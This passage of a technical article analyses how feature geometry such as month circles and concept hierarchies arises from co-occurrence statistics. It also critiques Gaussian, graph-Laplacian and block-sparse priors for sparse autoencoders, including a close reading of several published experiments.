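where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding the two words in the same stretch of text, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were independent. M is positive for words that occur together more often than chance predicts. Earlier work showed that the word vectors are built from the largest eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

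Because of that scaling, related words stay close even when the vectors have extra dimensions. If M has no negative eigenvalues and the vectors have enough dimensions, the dot products between word vectors equal the entries of M. For example, if M were the covariance matrix of the six features above, six-dimensional word vectors would have a cosine of 0.8 within each group. The autoencoder without weight decay gives a cosine of 0 with six dimensions, because it weights all the components it keeps equally, while the embedding model gives more weight to the larger ones.

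The derivation of circles starts from a symmetry: how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them, whatever the time of year. A version with four seasons shows why this leads to a circle. Let M be 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. In the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the eigenvectors are:

- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8
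- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both with eigenvalue 1
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.2

The first coordinate is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it. The next two place spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The last coordinate shifts them slightly to either side of that circle's plane.

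With more words, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves that go around the year once, twice, three times and so on. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the time between two words, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles is proportional to

1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ sets how slowly it falls off. The slowest waves have the largest amplitudes, so the first two components show a circle and later ones add ripples. For historical years, which have a beginning and an end, the same reasoning gives an open curve. Karkada and colleagues found good agreement with vectors trained on Wikipedia and with the internal activations of large language models.

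The researchers then removed all information about how often months occur with each other. The 1,000-dimensional word vectors, for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months in order on a circle. (The researchers left out "May" because it has other meanings.) Many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the months' order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help recover it.

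The circle thus arises from the whole vocabulary. Measuring only how the twelve months relate to each other would leave out much of what determines their positions, and so would a model that allowed no links between months and other words.

### Hierarchies from distance in a tree

A similar derivation applies to nested categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* starts from the observation that words more steps apart in WordNet occur together less often. On average, M falls by about 70% with each step.

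"Flower" and "tree" are both plants, and "bird" and "fish" are both animals. Words in the same category are two steps apart, which gives a fitted M of 0.17, and words in different categories are four steps apart, which gives 0.014. For these four words alone, the eigenvector that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of 2.11. The eigenvectors that separate flower from tree and bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.80, so the broad division comes first. The paper proves that this coarse-to-fine order holds for the leading divisions of any full binary tree in which M is positive and decreases with distance.

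The researchers tested the prediction on many sampled trees of 15 words each. Both word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched the prediction much better than vectors with shuffled labels did. The test excluded ambiguous words, so it does not show how a model places a word that belongs to several branches.

They also repeated Park and colleagues' test, which measures the angle between a parent concept's vector and the vector from the parent to its child. Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve also gave nearly right angles, even though they were not built to ensure that adding one concept leaves others unchanged. This weakens the case that right angles exist because they are useful to the model. Some of the agreement may come from averaging over the words in each category.

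### Agreement between training runs

If the statistics of the data determine the layout, networks that start from different random weights should learn similar layouts. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this with small classifiers in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must predict the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer.

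The researchers trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs whose evidence appeared together. In the third, which they call global correlation, the classes formed a ring and neighbours on the ring were often active together. For each kind of data, they listed the cosines between each network's class directions and correlated the lists for all 45 pairs of networks.

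| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Global correlation almost entirely determined the layout, while pairing left most of it undetermined. These figures describe the networks' own directions, so they don't conflict with the finding that SAEs trained on the same activations learn different features.

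A layout can be reproducible without placing related features close together. In the paired data, the two classes in each pair became orthogonal. Stevinson and colleagues attribute this to the need to avoid interference between classes that are often active together. Correlated features can substitute for one another in an autoencoder, but a classifier has to keep them separate to determine which of two classes has more evidence.

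Image classifiers trained from scratch also produced similar layouts across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and placed "cat" near "dog". The agreement disappeared when the researchers started from a network pretrained on millions of images. The resulting classifiers identified the ten test classes almost perfectly, spaced them about equally, and put them in a different order on each run. The researchers suggest that the earlier layouts reflected which classes the networks had trouble distinguishing. If so, some closeness between related features would fade as a model improves.

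### From small models to transformers

The autoencoders only need to reproduce their input, whereas a language model predicts the next token and can discard whatever does not help. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer with 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 16,000 words. But they trained it to report, at each position, which words had appeared so far, so the result tests the architecture more than the usual training objective.

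These autoencoders and word2vec also give each word one fixed direction, while a transformer's activation for a word depends on the context. In an example from Karkada and colleagues, when the prompt makes clear that "May" refers to the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from one layer to the next. The co-occurrence theory does not describe this process. It also does not cover features that are not words, such as a text's tone or the correctness of a piece of code, unless their joint activity follows similar statistics.

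The autoencoders also simplify by using the same matrix W to store features and to read them out, so reconstruction constrains the feature directions. If a linear autoencoder had a separate readout matrix and no weight decay, its reconstruction loss would not determine the angles between features, just as a language model's output probabilities do not. A transformer's later layers can read its activations in many ways, so the angles may depend on details of training that these autoencoders leave out.

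The evidence from language models is also less direct. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with existing models, but they deleted the month pairs only from the statistics used to build the word vectors. Training a language model on text with altered co-occurrences would be a stronger test of whether co-occurrence causes the geometry.

Finally, a task can create geometry without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to state the relative position of two American cities, such as north-west. No two inputs were correlated in either task. The first network arranged its numbers in circles, and the second learned a map, from which a linear probe recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Both networks used these layouts. In the city network, keeping only the map coordinates reduced accuracy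 from 98% to 93%, while removing only those coordinates reduced it to 22%.

Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether a layout reflects which features are active together, but this check will not always separate them. In a language model, the circle of months could have both origins, because months co-occur in a cyclic pattern in text, and Engels and colleagues showed that models also use the circle for calculations with dates.

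## What block-diagonal and graph-Laplacian priors assume

To use the structure among features in an SAE, a researcher has to write it down as a prior. Yuxiao Li and colleagues proposed block-diagonal and graph-Laplacian priors, which are both Gaussian and so simple enough to analyse by hand. The analysis shows that these priors favour different codes from the ones they should favour, given the measurements.

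### The variational objective

An ordinary SAE encoder turns an activation into a single code. A variational autoencoder (VAE) turns it into a probability distribution over codes, q(z | x). Li, Panteleev and colleagues (2025), in *From Oragnized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, use a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance S, both computed from the activation. They apply it to a model that predicts one layer's activations from another's, but the objective has the same form for an SAE:

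average of ‖x − W_dec z‖² / 2σ² + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average is over codes drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior p(z), and β sets its weight. For k latents and a prior N(0, Σ) with precision matrix Λ = Σ⁻¹, the divergence is

½ [tr(ΛS) + μᵀΛμ − log det(ΛS) − k]

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the second term depends on μ, so the penalty on the code itself is ½ μᵀΛμ. This equals −log p(μ) up to a constant, which is the penalty that Bayes' rule gives for an SAE with a single code per activation. Li, Panteleev and colleagues derive it by letting S shrink to zero, but the logarithm then grows without limit, so it is safer to hold S fixed. If training also learns Σ, the logarithm has to stay in the loss. Otherwise training could remove the penalty by shrinking Λ to zero.

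If Σ is block-diagonal, so is its inverse, and the penalty becomes a sum with one term per group. For a group of two latents with variance 1 and correlation ρ, that term is

(μ₁² + μ₂² − 2ρμ₁μ₂) / 2(1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.8, the code (1, 1) costs 0.56 and the code (1, −1) costs 5. With ρ = 0, each costs 1.

The Laplacian prior specifies the precision instead of the covariance, as Λ = L + εI, where L = D − W. The degree Dᵢᵢ is the sum of the weights of all links from latent i, so each link contributes wᵢⱼzᵢ² + wᵢⱼzⱼ² − 2wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ to the quadratic form. Therefore

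zᵀLz = Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)², summing over the links

The penalty from L is zero for two linked latents that are equally active. Raising every latent by the same amount also leaves this penalty unchanged, so L has no inverse and a prior using L alone would not be a proper distribution. Adding the small term εI makes the matrix invertible and the prior proper.

For two latents, the priors are interchangeable. The Laplacian prior gives them a correlation of w/(w + ε), so w = 2.22 and ε = 0.56 reproduce the block with ρ = 0.8. With three latents, the priors can differ. In the earlier example of recipes, ovens and flour, suppose recipes is linked to each of the other two with weight 1, and ε = 0.25. Ovens and flour then have a correlation of 0.55 without being linked, because a zero in the precision matrix, like a zero Ising coupling, still allows two latents to be correlated through a third. The block-diagonal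 prior sets the covariance between groups to zero, which rules out any correlation between them.

### Latents, tokens or neurons

Let Z hold the codes for a batch of tokens, with one row per token and one column per latent. Summing zᵀLz over the tokens gives tr(Z L Zᵀ), where L has one row and one column per latent. In tr(Zᵀ L Z), L instead has one row and one column per token, and the penalty makes the codes of linked tokens similar. A Laplacian can also act on the decoder matrix, which has one row per neuron and one column per latent.

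| Penalty | Nodes of the graph | What a link makes similar |
|---|---|---|
| tr(Z L Zᵀ) | latents | the activities of two latents |
| tr(Zᵀ L Z) | tokens | the codes of two tokens |
| tr(W_dec L W_decᵀ) | latents | two decoder directions |
| tr(W_decᵀ L W_dec) | neurons | two neurons' weights across the dictionary |

The last row describes the kind of penalty that Yeon and colleagues use.

The four-token table in the first section shows how the first two penalties differ. On both tokens A and D, latent 1 has strength 2 and latent 3 has strength 1, and both latents are inactive on the other tokens. A link of weight 1 between these latents adds a penalty of (2 − 1)² on each of the two tokens, or 2 in total, even though the latents are always active together. A link of weight 1 between tokens A and D adds no penalty, because their codes are identical.

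The post by Li, Panteleev and colleagues mixes a prior that links latents with one that links examples. It defines the rows of Z as examples. Its pairwise formula compares columns, which links latents, but its trace, tr(Zᵀ L Z), links examples. The researchers built the graph by converting sentences to vectors with E5, a text-embedding model, and finding each sentence's 256 nearest neighbours. Sentences are inputs, and the post gives no rule for turning links between them into links between latents, so it is unclear which prior the experiment tested.

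Older notation may have contributed to this. Researchers developed graph-regularised sparse coding for images around 2010, using graphs that joined similar images. They usually gave each image a column of Z rather than a row, so their tr(Z L Zᵀ) links inputs.

### A free decoder can absorb the covariance

Suppose that codes follow N(0, Σ), and that an activation is W_dec z plus independent noise of variance σ² in each dimension. The activations then follow

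N(0, W_dec Σ W_decᵀ + σ²I)

Let Σ^½ be the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Replacing the decoder with W_dec Σ^½ and the prior covariance with I leaves this distribution unchanged. A model with correlated codes and a model with independent codes can therefore fit any data equally well if the decoder is free to change.

For example, suppose two features have orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their activities have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The columns of Σ^½ are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Two independent features with these directions produce the same distribution of activations, so no amount of data could show whether the features are active together or point in similar directions, a distinction that a prior over codes is supposed to respect.

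A block-diagonal covariance does not solve this problem. Independent Gaussian codes with equal variances keep the same distribution under any rotation, including one that mixes latents from different groups. One can therefore exchange any valid covariance for any other by rotating and rescaling the decoder. A good fit is not evidence for a particular grouping, and learning the covariance Σ alongside the decoder does not let the model fit any new distribution.

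Statisticians call this problem factor rotation. According to *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023), they encountered it decades ago in factor analysis, where a rotation gives the latent variables quite different values without changing the distribution of the data.

Restricting the encoder can make the solution unique. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, analysed a linear VAE whose prior treats the latents as independent. The exact distribution of codes given an activation has precision I + W_decᵀW_dec/σ². An encoder that can output only a diagonal covariance can match this distribution only if the decoder directions are orthogonal. Lucas and colleagues prove that the best decoder for such an encoder consists of scaled principal components of the data, as long as their variances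 differ. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) reports that trained linear VAEs fitted the data with either a full or a diagonal encoder covariance, but only those with a diagonal covariance aligned their latents with the data's independent components.

With a structured prior, the precision becomes Λ + W_decᵀW_dec/σ². It is diagonal only if

dᵢ · dⱼ = −σ²Λᵢⱼ for every pair of latents

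where dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. For a Laplacian prior, −Λᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between i and j. A diagonal encoder, the usual choice in VAEs, therefore favours dictionaries in which linked latents have similar directions and unlinked latents are orthogonal. A large dictionary can satisfy this only approximately, since it has more latents than dimensions. The prior does shape the dictionary in this case, but through a limitation of the encoder. If the decoder directions later match the graph, that is poor evidence that the graph was right, because training favoured the match.

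A unique solution may also be wrong. The principal components in Lucas and colleagues' result are orthogonal, so there cannot be more of them than there are dimensions, but features in superposition outnumber the dimensions.

Non-Gaussian codes are a better solution. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that if the codes are independent and none of them is Gaussian, the data determine the decoder directions up to order and scale, even with Gaussian noise. There can be more directions than dimensions, but no two may be parallel. For example, if usually only one of two sparse latents is active, most activations lie along two lines, which give the decoder directions. Correlated Gaussian codes violate both the independence and the non-Gaussianity assumptions. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025),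 even two Gaussian components are enough to lose uniqueness.

Features need not be independent if the codes are sparse enough. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. It proves that no other exact dictionary of the same size is as sparse, and that a smaller one would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs. Some combinations can be more common than others, so the features can be correlated. But if each day of the week is a separate feature and the days never occur together, the assumption that every combination occurs is false.

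### Correlation without sparsity

An SAE latent is exactly zero on most tokens, but a Gaussian prior assigns that value probability zero. Under a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, a latent's absolute value is below 0.01 only 0.8% of the time.

The penalty has the same problem. Suppose a single latent z has to reconstruct a number x. Minimising (x − z)² + Λz² gives z = x/(1 + Λ), which is small when Λ is large but zero only when x is zero. With the L1 penalty λ|z| instead, the best z is exactly zero whenever x is between −λ/2 and λ/2.

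When several codes reconstruct an activation equally well, a Gaussian prior with independent latents spreads the activity out. The activation (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the first section had two exact reconstructions, and a third combines their latents:

| Active latents | L1 penalty, Σ\|zᵢ\| | Gaussian penalty, Σzᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.6 on latents 1 and 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 2 on latent 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on latents 1, 2 and 4 | 2.4 | 2 |

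The Gaussian penalty is lowest for the least sparse code. Adding correlations to the prior changes which latents share the activity, but the penalty remains quadratic and produces no exact zeros.

Applying a ReLU to the codes produces far too few zeros. A latent that follows a Gaussian centred on zero is positive half the time, whereas the latents in the Gemma dictionary with the lobes were active on about 0.25% of tokens on average. A Gaussian prior with a linear decoder also implies Gaussian activations. The likelihood then depends on the real activations only through their mean and covariance, so it leaves out the evidence that rare, strong activity could provide about individual features.

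Researchers can add a sparsity penalty to the Gaussian penalty. Li, Panteleev and colleagues list an L1 term as optional in their training loss. With this term, the prior is proportional to exp(−λ‖z‖₁ − ½zᵀΛz). This prior is not Gaussian, so a change in the decoder can no longer exactly offset a change in the covariance.

A sparse prior does not always make a VAE's latents sparse. *Comparison of Variational Methods in SAEs* describes training runs in which all 8,192 latents stayed active under Gaussian, Laplace and spike-and-slab priors, though it suggests that changes to the code might fix this. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) identify weaknesses in both SAEs and VAEs, propose a hybrid of the two, and prove that its best solutions recover certain kinds of data spread over several manifolds.

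### Mutually exclusive concepts

A Laplacian with positive weights favours equal activity in linked latents. Ignoring the small ε term, the penalty for two latents linked with weight w is w for the code (1, 0) and zero for (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that seven latents represent the days of the week, with a link of weight w between every pair. For a token that mentions Monday, the penalty is 6w if only the Monday latent is active, at strength 1. The penalty is zero if all seven are active at 1/7, but that code doesn't distinguish one day from another.

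Training can avoid the penalty without making the dictionary easier to interpret. It can keep all seven latents active and encode the day in small differences between their activations, or keep all seven inactive and represent the days with unlinked latents. A graph based on similarity of meaning makes this problem likely because it links Monday to Thursday as days of the week, even though Ising couplings between such latents tend to be negative.

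Exclusivity between rare features barely affects their covariance. If each day-of-the-week feature is active on 0.1% of tokens and no two are ever active together, the correlation between any two is about −0.001, so an accurate covariance matrix would contain almost no trace of the family. Setting the correlation to 0.8 would create a visible block but misdescribe the data. The prior would then penalize one fully active day, (1, 0), by 1.39 and two half-active days, (0.5, 0.5), by only 0.14.

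One response is to use a signed graph, with negative links between latents that exclude each other. For these links, the standard signed Laplacian replaces (zᵢ − zⱼ)² with (zᵢ + zⱼ)². The table compares it with other penalties on two latents, each with weight 1.

| Penalty | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: \|z₁\| + \|z₂\| | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Positive link: (z₁ − z₂)² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
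| Negative link: (z₁ + z₂)² | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Product: z₁z₂ | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Number of active latents | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The negative link discourages strong joint activity, but its penalty depends only on the sum of the two activities, so it is the same for (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

Changing the weights would not help as long as the prior is Gaussian. The penalty of any Gaussian prior is convex, so the penalty on a code halfway between two others is never higher than the average of their penalties. The code (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the prior treats the two latents alike, the two exclusive codes have the same penalty, and the penalty on the shared code is never higher. For an SAE that has to represent days, months or animal species, this is a more serious problem than a badly chosen graph, because a better graph would not fix it.

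The product penalty prefers exclusive codes. With non-negative activities and an added L1 term, it corresponds to a valid prior proportional to exp(−λ(z₁ + z₂) − wz₁z₂), where w acts much like a negative Ising coupling. A penalty on the number of active latents also prefers exclusive codes and needs no graph, but it treats every pair of latents alike, so it doesn't encode which latents form a family.

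### Switching whole blocks on and off

If a family shares a low-dimensional subspace, its members need not be separate latents. Block sparsity gives the family a block of b coordinates, which are either all zero or free to vary together. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) derives this from a "spike-and-slab" prior. Each block is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike). Otherwise its coordinates are drawn uniformly from a b-dimensional ball of radius R and volume V (the slab).

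The penalty is again −log p(z). An inactive block contributes −log(1 − π). An active one contributes −log π + log V, whatever its position in the ball. The difference between them is the cost of switching a block on. Multiplying the whole objective by the noise variance σ² gives

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log(V(1 − π)/π)

With π = 0.01 and R = 10, the penalty for switching on a block is 7.6σ² for one dimension, 10.3σ² for two and 12.9σ² for three. Two separate one-dimensional latents would incur a penalty of 15.2σ², so a two-dimensional block has the lower penalty when a concept needs both coordinates. A single one-dimensional latent has the lowest penalty when one coordinate is enough.

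Fel and colleagues conclude that larger blocks must improve reconstruction enough to justify their extra dimensions, but this depends on the radius R. With R = 1, a 16-dimensional ball has a volume of only 0.24, so switching on such a block would incur a smaller penalty than switching on a single latent. The radius depends on the units of the activities, so in practice λ must be tuned rather than taken from the derivation.

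Monday and Thursday are different positions on a circle in a two-dimensional block. Either one adds λ to the penalty, and the block can hold only one position at a time, so it represents mutually exclusive days without negative links. An ordinary L0 penalty counts each active latent, so it is lower when one latent points straight at Monday than when two latents serve as coordinates for the circle. Fel and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect a mismatched prior to split curved concepts among many latents.

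The slab can be Gaussian instead of uniform, which adds a quadratic penalty to active blocks. Each block then has its own covariance, as in the block-diagonal prior, but can also be exactly zero on most tokens, which that prior did not allow. The covariance adds little, since the block's directions can absorb it as before. The switch that turns each block on or off matters more, along with the choice of directions it controls. The switch also makes the codes non-Gaussian, so mixing directions from different blocks would now change the distribution of activations.

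Rotating the directions inside a block together with its coordinates leaves the reconstruction unchanged. If the penalty is also unchanged by this rotation, it can depend on the coordinates z_g of block g only through their norm ‖z_g‖. Individual latents inside the block then have no meaning of their own, so researchers have to interpret the subspace as a whole.

Finding the best set of active blocks is computationally hard in general. The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced in 2006, replaces the count with the sum of the blocks' lengths, Σ‖z_g‖, and so gives a convex penalty. Its basic step multiplies each block by

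max(1 − θ/‖z_g‖, 0)

With θ = 1, the block (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2). The block (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes zero. The drawback, as with the L1 penalty, is that active blocks shrink too.

Fel and colleagues also trace block sparsity to independent subspace analysis, which Hyvärinen and Hoyer applied to natural images in 2000. The method learned groups of image filters and used the combined strength of each group as its output. Like complex cells in the visual cortex, a group responded to a pattern but was not sensitive to its exact position in the image. The method discarded the position within the subspace, whereas a block-sparse dictionary keeps it to describe where a concept lies on its circle or surface.

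The block prior assumes that each concept fits inside a subspace whose dimension the researcher has chosen. If the seven days had seven unrelated directions, they would need a seven-dimensional block, and a uniform slab over that block would make every mixture of days as likely as a single day. The penalty is a sum over blocks, so the prior also assumes that blocks, rather than individual latents, are independent. For example, activity in a block for days would not lower the penalty on a block for months.

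### Assumptions already in the encoder

Changing the penalty does not change the assumptions built into the encoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE encoder as a linear map followed by a projection, which replaces the map's output with the nearest vector in an allowed set. This set contains all non-negative vectors for ReLU, and only those with at most K non-zero entries for TopK.

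The allowed set determines the region of activation space in which a latent is active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region lies on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. With TopK, whether a latent is active depends on the activations of the other latents. This makes the regions wedge-shaped, which suits concepts that differ in direction. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every token, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

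Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, where each cluster stood for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line could separate them from the rest. They scored each latent by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents scored rather low on both.

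In a second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other SAEs could use more latents for the larger clusters.

Adding a graph penalty to an existing SAE with a ReLU encoder can move the encoder's flat boundaries but cannot make them curved. A ReLU would also restrict each block to the part of its subspace with non-negative coordinates, so Fel and colleagues allow negative coordinates.

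Hindupur and colleagues built an encoder called SpaDE to show that encoders can build in different assumptions. It measures the distances from an activation to a set of learned points and converts them into non-negative activities that sum to 1, many of them exactly zero. Its best latents scored 1 on both kinds of cluster, and it adapted the number of active latents to each cluster's dimension. But SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and its latents can become too specialised under strong sparsity.

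The experiments also used only mutually exclusive concepts, so each input belonged to a single cluster. An activation in a language model usually combines several concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues note that we might then expect latents to fire together in different patterns.

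## Tests of Gaussian and graph-Laplacian priors

In theory, a Gaussian prior should produce dense codes, and a good fit should be weak evidence that the prior's groups or links are correct. The 2025 series that proposed block-diagonal and graph-Laplacian priors includes three sets of training experiments, on synthetic data, GPT-2 and smaller language models. Only the GPT-2 experiment used a graph.

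### Synthetic data with known correlations

In June 2025, Yuxiao Li and colleagues compared an SAE trained with an L1 penalty to a VAE with a Gaussian prior. Both had 32 latents. For each of six covariance patterns, the researchers drew 10,000 codes from a Gaussian, turned them into data points with a known decoder, and added noise.

| Pattern among the true features | Error, SAE | Error, VAE | Active latents, SAE | Active latents, VAE |
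|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, unequal variances | 0.015 | 0.010 | 8 | 12 |
| Two at 45 degrees | 0.020 | 0.014 | 8 | 12 |
| Three with correlations of 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 10 | 14 |
| Three with correlations of −0.8 | 0.030 | 0.022 | 10 | 13 |
| A mixture of the previous two | 0.028 | 0.020 | 11 | 14 |
| A random covariance matrix | 0.032 | 0.025 | 12 | 15 |

The VAE's error was 22% to 33% lower than the SAE's, but it used 25% to 50% more latents per data point. The researchers describe the VAE's codes as at least as sparse as the SAE's, but their measure counts non-zero entries, so a higher number means a denser code. More active latents usually allow better reconstruction, so a fair comparison would use the same number for both models.

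A model can also have a lower error without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four SAE types they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Yuxiao Li and colleagues also knew the true directions, but they give no figures for how well either model recovered them. In the first two patterns, the data contain only two features, but the SAE used 8 latents per point and the VAE used 12, so neither model seems to have found the simplest description.

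The experiment provides even less evidence about correlated priors. The researchers describe two versions of the VAE. One has an isotropic prior, which treats the latents as independent with equal variance. The other learns a full covariance matrix together with the decoder. They conclude that the learned covariance worked better, but their tables have only one VAE column and don't compare the two priors.

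The data were also poorly suited to such a comparison. The true codes were Gaussian rather than sparse, so they matched the VAE's prior better than the SAE's, and the distribution of the data could not determine the feature directions. The models had as many dimensions as latents, so there was no superposition to undo. The fourth pattern is also impossible as described. If three features with variance 1 all had correlations of −0.8 with one another, the variance of their sum would be negative (3 − 4.8 = −1.8).

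*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) offers a more suitable test. It provides synthetic activations with correlation, hierarchy and superposition, along with the true features and when each one is active. The standard version has 16,384 features. A researcher could use it to check whether an SAE with a structured prior recovers more of the true features than an ordinary SAE at the same sparsity.

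### A graph penalty on GPT-2

The experiment in *From Organized Shelves to Layered Catalogs*, published in July 2025, used real activations and an SAE variant called a crosscoder. An ordinary SAE reconstructs the activations of one layer, whereas a crosscoder uses one code to reconstruct several layers, with a separate set of decoder directions for each. A single latent can therefore represent a concept that persists across layers.

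The researchers trained three crosscoders on GPT-2's activations on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The first had an L1 penalty. The second had a KL term that pulled the codes towards an isotropic Gaussian. The third had the graph penalty Σ wᵢⱼ(zᵢ − zⱼ)² and no L1 term.

| Penalty | R² | "Dead" latents | Mean firing rate | Median firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.940 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
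| Graph | 0.935 | 84.7% | 15.3% | 5.4% |
| Isotropic Gaussian | 0.687 | 13.2% | 86.8% | 87.5% |

The researchers conclude that a structured penalty can replace L1, because the graph penalty gave nearly the same R² as L1 and also produced many zeros. They think the isotropic prior did poorly because it does not account for which inputs are related.

The column of dead latents probably shows the average share of zeros in a code. The post defines a dead latent as one that never fires, but in every row this percentage and the mean firing rate add up to almost exactly 100%. Also, if more than half of the latents never fired, the median firing rate over all latents would be zero, which it isn't in the first two rows. If the column does show the share of zeros, the graph crosscoder used about twice as many latents per input as the L1 crosscoder and still reconstructed the activations slightly less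 well.

Which latents the graph linked may also have had little to do with the zeros. Each node had 256 neighbours, so if a latent is active at strength 1 while its neighbours are off, the penalty is 256 times the weight of a link, whichever latents those neighbours are. Almost any graph with that many links would discourage isolated activity in the same way. The post doesn't report a run with the same number of links shuffled, which would show whether it matters which latents are linked, or a run with no penalty, which would show how many zeros the encoder produces by itself.

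It is also unclear whether the penalty compared latents or sentences, because the researchers built the graph from sentences. If it compared sentences, most links would have had no effect, because the researchers did not arrange for linked sentences to appear in the same batch.

To see whether the codes reflected the graph, the researchers listed the nearest neighbours according to each crosscoder and counted how many were also neighbours in the graph.

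| Neighbours listed | Precision, L1 | Precision, graph |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.0129 | 0.0134 |
| 128 | 0.0235 | 0.0236 |
| 256 | 0.0547 | 0.0528 |

They interpret the first row as evidence that the graph penalty better preserves local neighbourhoods. But the difference is only 0.86 correct neighbours out of 64 instead of 0.82. With 256 neighbours, L1 got more correct, 14.0 compared with 13.5. L1 also scored slightly higher at all three sizes on NDCG, which gives more weight to the top of the list. The researchers suggest that L1 scored higher on NDCG because some links in the graph ran in only one direction, and that a symmetric graph would close the gap.

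Precision rises about fourfold as the list gets longer, so the nearest items in code space were less likely to be neighbours in the graph than more distant ones. Precision normally falls with list length, because the closest matches come first. Until this rise is explained, differences of a few per cent between the models are weak evidence that one is better.

The R² values may be hard to compare as well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that, in some models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the variance but missed a third of the variance outside that direction. If one direction held 90% of the variance in the GPT-2 experiment and both of the better crosscoders reconstructed it perfectly, the L1 crosscoder would have missed 60% of the remaining variance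 and the graph crosscoder 65%.

The isotropic result is easier to explain. The code was active nearly everywhere, with an average strength of only 0.046, compared with 1.39 for L1, as expected from a squared penalty. But the researchers also compared a KL term in one model with a direct penalty in another, so the gap between 0.687 and 0.935 doesn't isolate the effect of the graph. They argue that the prior, rather than the KL term, explains the gap. A Gaussian prior built from the graph and trained with its own KL term would test this, and they list it as a next step.

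The post reports one result per model and no repeated seeds. The experiment shows that a crosscoder can train with a graph penalty without losing much reconstruction quality, but it provides no good evidence that the graph improved anything.

### When a Gaussian prior is only a squared penalty

The third set of experiments dropped the structure from the prior and tested whether a variational SAE works at all. Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) expected sampling to improve the dictionary. If each latent's activity is drawn from a Gaussian around the encoder's output, similar features become easier to confuse, so training should push them apart. The team began with GELU-1L, a single-layer language model, and found that the KL term alone did not make the codes sparse, so they combined it with TopK.

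The variational SAE's decoder directions were expected to be more spread out than the ordinary SAE's, but they were slightly less so. With 64 latents active at a time, the average cosine similarity between decoder directions was 0.0058 in the variational SAE and 0.0001 in the ordinary one, though both values are tiny.

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (Baker and Li, September 2025), in its first version, reported negative results overall for Pythia-70M, another small language model. The variational SAE scored better than an ordinary TopK SAE on two tests of disentanglement, but it had 82% fewer living features and reconstructed activations less well.

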